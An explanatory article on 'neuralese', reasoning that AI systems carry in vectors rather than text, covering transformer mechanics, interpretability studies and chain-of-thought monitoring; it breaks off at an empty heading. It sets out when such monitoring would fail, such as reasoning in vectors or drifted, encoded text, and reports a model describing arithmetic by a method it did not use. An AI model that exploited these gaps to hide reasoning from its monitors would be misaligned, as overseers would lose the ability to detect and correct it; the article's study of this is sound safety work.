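# Neuralese: why AI systems do not think in human language, and what readable checkpoints can show

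## What a language model writes down, and what "neuralese" means

Neuralese is a name for reasoning, memory or messages that an AI system carries in lists of numbers rather than human language. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in and produces text, but everything in between is arithmetic on long lists of numbers that nobody can read like a sentence. Current models write out much of their working before they answer, which gives people something to inspect. The word neuralese comes up mostly in arguments about whether models will keep doing this, or whether developers will build models that do their long thinking in numbers and write little of it down.

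Since 2017, people have used "neuralese" to mean at least four different things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a language model produces a word.

### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. When one receives the text "17 × 24 =", the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 entries. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for every entry. This step is called embedding. The table gives the same vector for "24" wherever "24" occurs, so at this point the vector contains no information about the nearby 17.

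The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and a small network then reworks each vector separately. Partway through the stack, the vector at "24" may also encode that 24 is being multiplied by 17. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

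At the top layer, the model uses the hidden state of the last token, here "=", to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The run from the bottom layer to the choice of a token is called a forward pass. The software then appends the new token to the text and begins another pass.

Attention at the new token needs information about all the earlier ones, so each layer computes two more vectors for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight later tokens give that token, and the value is the content they receive. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes how software stores these vectors in a key-value cache, since they stay the same for the rest of the text. The cache saves computation but adds no information. If it were deleted, running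 the same text through the model again would reproduce the same keys and values.

The direction in which information can travel matters for everything that follows. Write $h_t^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token number $t$ after layer $l$, and $L$ for the number of layers. Then

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid h_t^{(L)}\big), \qquad h_{t+1}^{(0)} = E(x_{t+1}).$$

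In the first equation, each layer takes input only from the layer beneath it, at the current token and earlier ones. The second equation samples the next token $x_{t+1}$ from the top hidden state, and the third embeds that token at the bottom of the stack. So if a model works something out at layer 60, it can use the result at later tokens only in layer 61 and above. The result can reach lower layers only through the third equation, whose only input is the chosen token.

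Each later token draws on the cached vectors of earlier tokens at every layer, and those vectors hold far more information than the tokens do. The forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* overstates what is lost between passes when it treats everything except the chosen token as deleted and dismisses the cache as irrelevant. The cache cannot, however, pass a result from a late layer back to an early one. A chain of dependent steps that stays inside the vectors can therefore be at most $L$ layers long, however much text is in the context.

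### Writing in order to think longer

A model that must answer "17 × 24" immediately has only one pass to compute it. If it can write first, it can write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", and add the two. Later passes take "340" as input, like any other token, and can use all their layers to process it. After $n$ written tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can be about $n \times L$ layers long, instead of $L$. The text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares the one-pass answer to a snap answer and the chain of thought to a journal that the model keeps rereading.

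According to Schulz, developers now train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before an answer, and the training strengthens whatever chains led to good answers. The reward usually depends on the answer alone. The chain comes out in English because the model learned to write from human text, but little in the later training keeps it in English. A long chain also doesn't prove that the model relies on what the words mean. Schulz cites an experiment in which models did better when they could produce meaningless filler tokens, which gave them more positions to compute at in parallel.

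Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text for signs of something a developer wants to catch, such as a plan to copy the model onto an outside server. People can read the text when there are few cases, but at scale developers use a second AI model that they trust, often a weaker one. Schulz bases a two-step safety argument on this monitoring. The developer shows that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without a chain of thought, then shows that a monitor catches any chain of thought that works towards it. The text need not be a full account of what happened inside the network, and Schulz grants that models sometimes answer from considerations they never mention. The argument requires only that dangerous reasoning be too long for the model to do without writing it down. It would fail if a model could reason at length in vectors.

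### The agents of 2017 and their translator

The word "neuralese" comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), which studied pairs of small, simple neural networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. The paper describes these messages as an artificial language "we might call 'neuralese.'" In its main example, two cars must cross the same intersection, and neither can see the other. At each step, a car's network receives an observation, its own memory vector and a message of 64 numbers from the other car, then produces an action and a message in return. Training adjusts the messages, along with everything else, based only on how well the pair does. The cars might be reporting their coordinates, or only announcing when they enter and leave the crossing, and we can't tell which by looking at the numbers.

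Translating it posed an odd problem, because no bilingual speakers exist and no text exists in both languages. Andreas and colleagues solved it by defining meaning as effect on belief. A listener in situation $x_b$ who receives message $z$ forms a belief about the speaker's situation $x_a$, which they write as $\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$. A good translation $z'$ of $z$ leaves the listener believing nearly the same thing, so they scored each candidate by the average difference between the two beliefs,

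$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \big],$$

where $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and zero means identical beliefs. The translator picks the human phrase with the lowest score. The more obvious method, taking whatever phrase people most often used in the same situations, favours common phrases even when they tell the listener little.

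Andreas and colleagues could instead have defined meaning as effect on action, and their reason for not doing so still applies to anyone trying to read a network's thoughts. Imagine one language with a word for each of three shapes, and another that can only call a shape "few" or "many", by its number of sides. The listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in their game only "few" gets the listener to pull the correct lever. A translator designed only to succeed at the task would therefore have to give a false translation. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve true beliefs, and proved that the resulting loss in performance has a limit. If the score $q$ is at most $D$, and rewards run from 0 to 1, an ideally rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. This limit is reassuring only when $D$ is small,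 since the permitted loss is already 0.2 at $D = 0.02$ and reaches 1, the full range of rewards, at $D = 0.5$.

The results were mixed. In games where one player had to point out a colour or a picture of a bird, translation by belief beat the alternatives, and a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated colour messages than with human ones. Translation did worse in the driving game, where the test was to tell from a message which of two situations its sender had been in. The networks were right 85% of the time with each other's messages. A simulated human was right 77% of the time with human messages and 57% with messages translated from neuralese, where guessing gives 50%. So the English translations lost most of the information in the networks' messages. Part of the reason may be that the translator could choose only among phrases that people had already used in the game,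 so anything no player had put into words would get the closest available phrase.

### From messages to thoughts

For some years this was what the word meant, and projects such as *Neural Babel*, which translates the signals of networks that learned a shared task together, still use it that way. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) gave it a second meaning in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which a company called OpenBrain equips its models in March 2027 with "neuralese recurrence and memory". The forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces the technical explanation. Recurrence means feeding vectors from the late layers back to the early ones, so that the bottom of the next pass receives $h_t^{(L)}$ itself, which can carry far more information than one token. Memory means storing the system's long-term notes as bundles of vectors too, some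 for a single task and others open to every agent in a company. The forecasters compare existing models to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing things down. They also write that, to their knowledge, no leading company had done this in its best models, and that the first AIs to automate AI research might still be thinking in mostly faithful English.

Schulz needed a stricter definition because he was setting up prediction markets, and someone would have to judge their outcomes. He says a reasoning model uses neuralese if its architecture lets some activation pass through at least part of the network an arbitrary number of times in sequence without ever being turned into a discrete state such as a token. This includes models that write tokens but also feed continuous vectors back to earlier layers. If every loop runs through tokens, the model doesn't use neuralese even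 when no human can understand them, a separate problem that Schulz calls encoded reasoning.

Others would set a numerical threshold for neuralese. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* puts it at 10,000 serial operations without a text bottleneck, and estimates that a forward pass of a present-day reasoning model has about 500.

The broadest definition of neuralese is also the most recent. According to *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), Microsoft's policy report *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) uses the term for AI reasoning or communication "hidden from, or unintelligible to, humans". This definition covers any AI reasoning or communication that people can't follow, whatever its medium. Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models to reason in neuralese or to use it with other AI systems, according to *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only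 AI understands* (Scribner, 2026). Scribner also notes that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not specify which agents are starting to communicate this way.

### Four cases

The definitions come apart as soon as one applies them to particular systems.

| System | Vector messages (2017) | Recurrence and memory | Loop that never becomes a token | Hidden or unintelligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
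| Hidden states of an ordinary model | No | No | No | Yes, if taken literally |
| Looped transformer | No | Recurrence only | Yes, if the loop can run on freely | Yes |
| Chain of thought in odd English | No | No | No | Yes, where people cannot follow it |
| Two agents exchanging vectors | Yes | Yes, where they share a memory | Yes, if the exchange goes back and forth | Yes |

In an ordinary model, each vector goes up the stack once and ends in the choice of a token. The cached keys and values outlast the pass, but only higher layers can build on them, so nothing loops back through the stack. The broad definition still covers these hidden states. Every forward pass does some work that no person can read, so a ban on hidden reasoning, taken literally, would forbid every transformer in service, including Microsoft's. Presumably nobody intends that, but a workable rule would then need a limit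 on how much unreadable work is allowed. *Reflections on neuralese* uses the word more loosely, for the "language" a model would use if it carried out its chain of thought in the space where it already works within a single pass. On that view, ordinary hidden states are very short passages in the same language.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Whether it counts as neuralese under the formal definition depends largely on the phrase "an arbitrary number of times". If the developers fix the count at four, the loop amounts to a deeper stack that reuses its weights, and people don't call a network neuralese just for being deep. If the loop can run for as long as the problem demands, it qualifies. The quantity test instead counts operations. A pass of 500 operations looped four times comes to 2,000 at most, well under the threshold. The question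 of how to classify looped models applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Linch, relying on press leaks, describes as a hybrid that loops internally and still writes a chain of thought.

The formal and broad definitions disagree about odd English. Schulz calls it linguistic drift and cites evaluations in which OpenAI's o3 model used familiar words in non-standard ways in its chain of thought. Baronchelli recounts an earlier case from 2017, when Facebook researchers found that two negotiating bots drifted away from human language if both learned from each other, and froze one of them to prevent it. Baronchelli also reports an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. The agents began calling the objects "red", "green" and so on. By the end, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object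 63% of the time, against 16% for agents from different groups. The transcript would be legible but would mislead anyone who took "red" for a colour. A reader of drifted text can still see every token and can hope to learn the new usage from more examples, which seems a good reason to distinguish such text from reasoning that never becomes text.

The original case of neuralese, two agents exchanging vectors, fits the formal definition better than one might expect. Andreas and colleagues point out that such a pair amounts to one recurrent network with its parts arranged in blocks, so a conversation between the agents is a loop in which nothing becomes a token. A single message sent one way is not a loop. The cars of 2017 would still not count in Schulz's markets, because he confines the term to language models.

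The relevant sense of "neuralese" depends on the claim being made. Claims that a network's internal representations are not English, or that people can partly translate them, are about hidden states in general, and they hold or fail whether or not the network runs in a loop. Claims that text slows a model's reasoning down are about recurrence. Claims about what agents lose by keeping notes and messages in words are about vector memory and the exchange of 2017. How much a model can work out between two readable steps is a question of quantity, so a loop that runs four times has to be distinguished from one that runs four thousand times. Warnings about oversight often use the broad sense, where it matters whether the monitor faces words it cannot follow or no words at all.

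## Why a network's internal representations are not English

Most arguments about neuralese start from hidden states in general. A network computes with vectors, and training shapes those vectors to be useful without pushing them towards English. Hardly anyone disputes the weak conclusion drawn from this, that the computation inside a single forward pass is not English. But many people dispute the stronger conclusion that long reasoning, spread over thousands of passes, must also stop being in English.

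Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a hidden state for being useful and never for resembling English.
2. Useful distinctions outnumber words, and a network has room to store them.
3. A hidden state is graded and holds many things at once, while a sentence consists of separate words in a fixed order.
4. So a network held to English inside would perform worse, or would give English words meanings of its own.

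The weak conclusion depends on little more than the claim about training. The claims about words and gradedness explain why networks depart from English when training allows it. The strong conclusion requires the last step, and it holds only if the loss in performance from using English outweighs whatever makes English convenient.

### What training rewards

When a model trains on human text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce

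$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p\big(x_{t+1} \mid h_t^{(L)}\big).$$

The next-token prediction loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next. It has no term that compares a middle layer's hidden state with a word. The hidden states of lower layers affect the loss only by changing the top hidden state, which affects it only through these token probabilities.

One can scramble a network's internal numbers without changing the loss. Suppose a layer passes a vector $h$ to the next layer, which multiplies it by a matrix $W$. If we replace $h$ with $Rh$, where $R$ is any rotation, and $W$ with $WR^{-1}$, every output stays the same because $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$. So even if the individual numbers in $h$ happened to mean something readable, the loss would not favor them over a rotated version.

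In a transformer, there is a limit to how hidden states can be scrambled without changing the output. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so rotating one layer's states requires rotating every other layer's states too, along with the input and output token vectors. This preserves the angles between hidden states and token vectors. A middle layer's state can therefore end up close to the vectors of related words, as a by-product of how the layers are connected. Most tests of what language a model "thinks" in rely on this closeness.

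### Trigonometry instead of carrying

Arithmetic is a good example of what a network does with this freedom, because everyone knows the method taught at school. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. A clock face adds modulo 12 in the same way, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. They gave the network 30% of the possible sums with their answers, and it learned to complete the rest. They then worked out its method from the weights.

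The network had turned the numbers into angles. For each number $a$ it stores $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so counting from 0 to 112 and back to 0 goes round a circle $k$ times. Its middle part multiplies these values and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

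This gives the angle of the sum. For every possible answer $c$, the last step computes a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With $k=1$, a wrong answer adjacent to the right one still has a cosine of 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer.

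That network never saw a word of English, but models trained on human text can also add in ways unlike a human's. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, reports this in three mid-sized language models. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, a number line wound into a coil. The position along the coil gives the number's size, and the position around it gives its place in a repeating cycle. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, the cycles include one of length 10, which tracks the last digit, and one of length 2, which separates odd from even. When the researchers altered a model's internal state to match a different number's place on the helix, the model's answer changed accordingly, which shows that the models use the helix when they compute.

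*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other finds its last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

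The description gives a correct way to add, but it isn't how Claude got the answer. Anthropic plausibly suggests that this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic with nothing to imitate. The mismatch applies to sums that fit into one forward pass. If a model writes out a long multiplication line by line, later passes take the written digits as input, so the model may actually be using the school method.

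### More distinctions than words

The memorised table in Claude contains an entry for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". English has no word for this. English can describe nearly any distinction with enough words, but networks need distinctions that it cannot express compactly, because a hidden state has to carry its content in one vector at one position, along with everything else in that vector.

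A feature is a property that a network represents, and researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of hidden states. Just as a two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

A small example shows how this works. Put three features into two dimensions, spaced evenly like the blades of a fan:

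$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

We read a feature by multiplying the state by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. We then set any negative reading to zero, as many networks do. If only $A$ is present, the state is $(1, 0)$ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, a perfect readout. If $A$ and $B$ are both present, the state is $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right pair is read at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel to $(0, 0)$ and every reading is 0.

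Superposition works as long as few features are present at once. This is generally true of language, since most topics are absent from most sentences. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements on their own when their inputs are sparse enough. Large networks have much more room. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by only about 1/64, so a vast number of features can share the space with little interference. Even the vectors for a model's vocabulary overlap. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that the smallest Llama-2, an openly available model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be at right angles.

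Because of superposition, each number in a hidden state contributes to many features and has no meaning of its own. *reflections on neuralese* adds that token vectors are very sparse in the large space of possible vectors, and that much of what a vector can express has no compact equivalent in existing tokens. The size of the space gives a network room for concepts without names, but it doesn't show how many the network has formed.

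### Graded and parallel

A hidden state can represent several words at once, each to any degree, whereas a sentence has one word in each position. A hidden state can also blend two languages in a way that a sentence can't. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) mixed, in varying proportions, the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in two languages. The model still named the right city about as reliably as before, while the language of its answer shifted with the mixture.

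A hidden state that is about to produce one word can also contain information about a later one. When Llama-3.1 wrote a Dutch sentence about people growing their own fruit, the idea of "growing" appeared in its hidden states several tokens before the model wrote the verb.

English can express doubt and list alternatives, but listing them takes space, and a reasoner who writes tends to pick one and go on. Shibo Hao, who built an early system that reasons in vectors, says in TRAILS's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* that when reasoning in vectors, "you can maintain these uncertainties in your thoughts" and still answer confidently at the end.

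### Do multilingual models work in English inside?

Some researchers have tested the weak conclusion by giving a model a task in French or Chinese and looking for English in its middle layers. They usually use the logit lens, which takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step to convert it into token probabilities.

Wendler and colleagues did this with Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nothing recognisable in the first 40. From layer 41 to 70, it gave the English word "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese word. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

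Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model's middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back, because most of each middle state pointed away from the token vectors. By their measure, the states' closeness to token vectors in general stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. The lens shows only the part of a state that bears on the next token.

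Schut and colleagues went further, arguing that models decide in English, or at least in a space centred on it. They had four open models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the middle layers. It did for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, whose training covered the fewest languages of the four, and for 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered 23. They also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector for it to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in, which should not happen if the internal space were language-neutral.

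Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama-3.1 and Aya, articles, prepositions and conjunctions rarely did. This counts against taking the idea that models think in English literally, because the lens mostly finds content words without the grammar that would make them sentences.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took a model's hidden states for the word "book" as it translated between several pairs of languages, averaged them, and inserted the average where the model was about to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", with higher probability than when it received a state from a single language pair. This suggests that the concept is not tied to particular languages, because averaging across them should then have blurred it. The same held in six other models. All the words were simple,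 so the result may not extend to a concept like *Waldeinsamkeit*, the German word for a feeling of being alone in the woods.

The language that appears in a model's internal representations also depends on its training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found that two models trained on a large amount of Japanese used Japanese internally when they processed Japanese text. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) gave a model sound clips with instructions in English. Of the leading words read from its middle layers, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first in 30% of music clips and 6% of other clips, so a general bias towards Chinese tokens does not fully explain the result.

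The most recent test, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026), applied three methods to the same hidden states and got three different answers. The plain logit lens found the most English. A version with an extra trained step found more of the task's language, perhaps because that step learns to predict the model's final output. The third method ignored the vocabulary and compared each hidden state with the typical hidden states for each language. It found less English than the plain lens did, and it showed languages mixing earlier. Bayazit and colleagues could follow the training of two models, and the methods disagreed throughout training in both. They say they cannot tell which method, if any, best reflects the computation.

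The earlier studies establish that models trained mostly on English lean towards English internally, but *LinguaMap* (2026)'s summary of them as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon now looks too strong. The size of the lean matters little to whether the representations are English, because a state that resembles "flower", 花 and *fleur* to different degrees, and also encodes the target language and the context, isn't a word in any of the three languages.

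### Human concepts in another format

A good objection to much of this is that a language model's concepts should be largely human, whatever their format. The model learns from text that people wrote, and it predicts that text well only if it picks up the distinctions people make. The experiment with "book" supports the objection, and even the helix represents something familiar, the last digit of a number.

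The objection is right about content, and it weakens any suggestion that hidden states are entirely alien, but it doesn't affect the weak conclusion. A musical score and a recording can have the same content, yet nobody could read the recording as a score. The arithmetic examples also show that a network can share our concepts without sharing our methods, since it uses our numbers but doesn't add them the way its training text does.

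The objection matters most for translation. A translator has a good chance of succeeding if most features correspond to things people already talk about, but a worse one if training moves models towards concepts that no person has needed. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* says this depends on how well human abstractions suit intelligent thought, which nobody knows. Training a model to imitate human text keeps it near human concepts. Training that rewards only right answers lacks this constraint, and developers now do much more of it than they used to.

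### People who reason without language

People may not reason in language either, though they use it constantly. Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has studied this for years using brain imaging and by working with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), she says that some people with severe aphasia can still do mathematics, find their way around and solve sudokus. She says the field's current best guess is that much of human thought resembles pieces of computer code more than words or pictures.

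Formal logic was the obvious place to look for an exception because it closely resembles grammar. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, a study from Fedorenko's group, scanned 29 adults. They first located each person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of nonwords. Then they gave participants easier and harder versions of reasoning tasks. In one task, participants saw that [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7] and had to work out the rule. In another they judged syllogisms, and in a third they looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns.

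| Comparison | Extra response in the language areas (% signal change) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against nonwords | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule against applying one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard against easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Harder reasoning problems barely engaged the brain's language areas. Finding rules and judging patterns engaged a brain network that responds to many kinds of demanding tasks, and the harder syllogisms engaged a separate set of areas.

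Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin." One worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of pattern reasoning, the men scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.

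Two patients is a small sample, but people with damage this severe are rare, and intact reasoning in even one of them is hard to explain if reasoning requires language. The evidence on pure deduction is weaker. The patients could not take the syllogism test because it consists of sentences. In the scanner, easy and hard syllogisms both strongly activated the language areas, which people need to read the syllogisms. Subtracting the activity for easy syllogisms from the activity for hard ones would hide any contribution that language makes equally to both. The study also leaves open whether people need language to learn to reason.

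The comparison with humans is only suggestive for neural networks. MIT's *Separating logic and language* points out that large language models train entirely on text, which no human does. Still, the human case shows that a reasoner can be fluent in a language and describe its reasoning in it, yet do the reasoning in something else.

### From a single pass to long reasoning

What would happen if developers did hold a network to English inside, say by forcing every hidden state to match some English phrase? In principle the network could not do better than before. If $C$ is the set of networks that satisfy the restriction, then

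$$\min_{\theta \in C} \mathcal{L}(\theta) \;\geq\; \min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

because the best network in a smaller set cannot beat the best in a larger one. *13 Arguments* reasons in the same way when it calls neuralese strictly more powerful than written reasoning in the limit. The network might also satisfy the restriction on paper and use English phrases as a code, much as the agents in the naming game that Baronchelli describes used colour words for objects that had no colour.

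The inequality is true, but its implications are limited. The two sides may be equal or differ by a negligible amount. It also describes the best possible network, which training may not find. In practice, a restriction can help a learner. *13 Arguments* mentions that separate units may be easier to check and correct than continuous vectors, in which small errors can build up.

Eric Drexler made a more detailed case that machines should move beyond words in *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). QNRs are "quasilinguistic neural representations". Drexler proposes replacing words with vectors, which can carry shades of meaning that no dictionary lists. The vector for "bank" in a sentence about fishing, for example, would already specify a riverbank. An explicit graph would replace grammar, with links showing which part relates to which, so a reader would not have to recover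 the structure from word order. Networks could write whole libraries in this form and search them by meaning. The underlying thought, as *13 Arguments* paraphrases it, is that it would be strange if the best language for such machines consisted of "tokens that represent mouth noises".

That seems right about the best possible language, because speech had to suit the human mouth, ear and memory, and machines don't have these limits. But training may not produce something better, and the gain may not justify the effort of switching. Drexler's proposal also keeps much of language, including distinct parts and explicit relations between them. So even if machines stop using words, they might not end up with one undivided stream of numbers.

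English has practical advantages when reasoning extends over many passes. Models can learn from an enormous amount of written reasoning, and no comparable body of reasoning exists in vectors. Models have to produce English essays and emails anyway, so a model with very different internal concepts would have to do extra work to translate them. A model can also reread its own text, find a mistake and try again, and it is unclear whether it could do this as well with vectors. People seem to benefit from language in a similar way. Kean and colleagues, who deny that we reason in language, suggest that words and diagrams help us by holding intermediate results.

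*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) tracked a model's written reasoning through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning leads to rewarded answers. Nobody prescribed a language, and in the first round of training 47% of the reasoning was in English and 42% in Chinese. By the second round, training had raised the English share to 83%, presumably because the model already reasoned best in English. The count only identifies languages, so it would miss English words that had changed their meaning, and the model could not reason in vectors.

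The strong conclusion therefore depends on how much better a model reasons when it doesn't have to write, which can't be determined from first principles. Informed opinion was split when *13 Arguments* appeared. It cites a prediction market that then gave a 47% chance that early transformative AIs would mainly use text.

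## How far hidden states can be put into words

Hidden states aren't in English, but they may still have English translations. No bilingual reader can check those translations, just as none could check translations of the vector messages of 2017. Researchers have to judge a translation in other ways, and the standards they use are easy to confuse. A description might let a reader predict what the model will do, contain enough detail for someone to rebuild the vector, or be true and leave out nothing important.

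A text can meet one of these standards and fail the others. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, "It is carrying the 1 and will write 95" predicts the output correctly, although Claude doesn't carry. "It is doing arithmetic" is true, but it predicts almost nothing, and nobody could rebuild the vector from it. Two networks trained together could also come to use the string "lamp lamp seven" as a code for this exact vector, so that one network could rebuild the vector from a text that means nothing to a human reader.

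Researchers can automatically score descriptions of hidden states on prediction and reconstruction. It is harder to tell whether a description is true, because there is no independent record of what a hidden state contains. The best available evidence usually comes from changing the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

### Reading a state through the vocabulary

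The cheapest method is the logit lens, which found "flower" halfway through a translation from French into Chinese. The final step that it borrows from the model multiplies a hidden state by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token and yields a score for each:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h)\big),$$

where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 20 as at the top. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so this is roughly right near the top of the stack and gets worse further down.

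Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of July 2026 corrects for the change between layers. If we nudge a hidden state at layer $l$, the top hidden states at that token and at all later tokens shift a little. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number at the top shifts for a small change in each number below. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts, then applies it before the final step:

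$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l h)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the vector unchanged. The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes what a state generally disposes the model to say with how that prompt happens to use the state. The averaged version ranks words by how strongly the state would tend to make the model say them, now or later.

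For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's "spider" direction for its "ant" direction and left the rest of the state alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps put the expected new answer first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models therefore use the information the lens reveals, at least in most of these cases.

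The same experiment strengthens the evidence that models lean towards English internally. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in its middle layers. Swapping "big" for "long" there changed its Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The earlier lens studies could show only that English words were present, while this swap shows that they can affect the output.

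### The part of a state that has words

The J-lens reads only a small part of a hidden state. The researchers call this part the J-space and define it as whatever can be formed by adding together a few of the lens's word directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, a measure of how much they differ from one another.

The lens captures more of what matters than its small share of the variance suggests. In the experiments reported in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers split the model's representation of a concept in two, and the J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. When they removed the most active J-space content at every token, Claude still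 wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

The model still relies heavily on the other 90%. When Claude continues a passage whose lines all break at a certain width, it breaks its own lines in about the right place. It must keep track of line length to do this, but no numbers appear in the lens. The numbers do appear when Claude is asked how long a line is. In that case, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changes its answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement while Claude is just continuing the passage doesn't move the line breaks. So a reader of the lens could get an accurate list of words and miss a quantity that the model was using at that moment.

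The lens has other gaps. It can show only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that a spider has eight legs or that eight spiders have legs. In roughly the first third of the layers, and at some positions in later layers, the words make no sense. The researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan, partly because a model that had practised a bad behaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, as it does with line breaks.

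### Asking a question about a state

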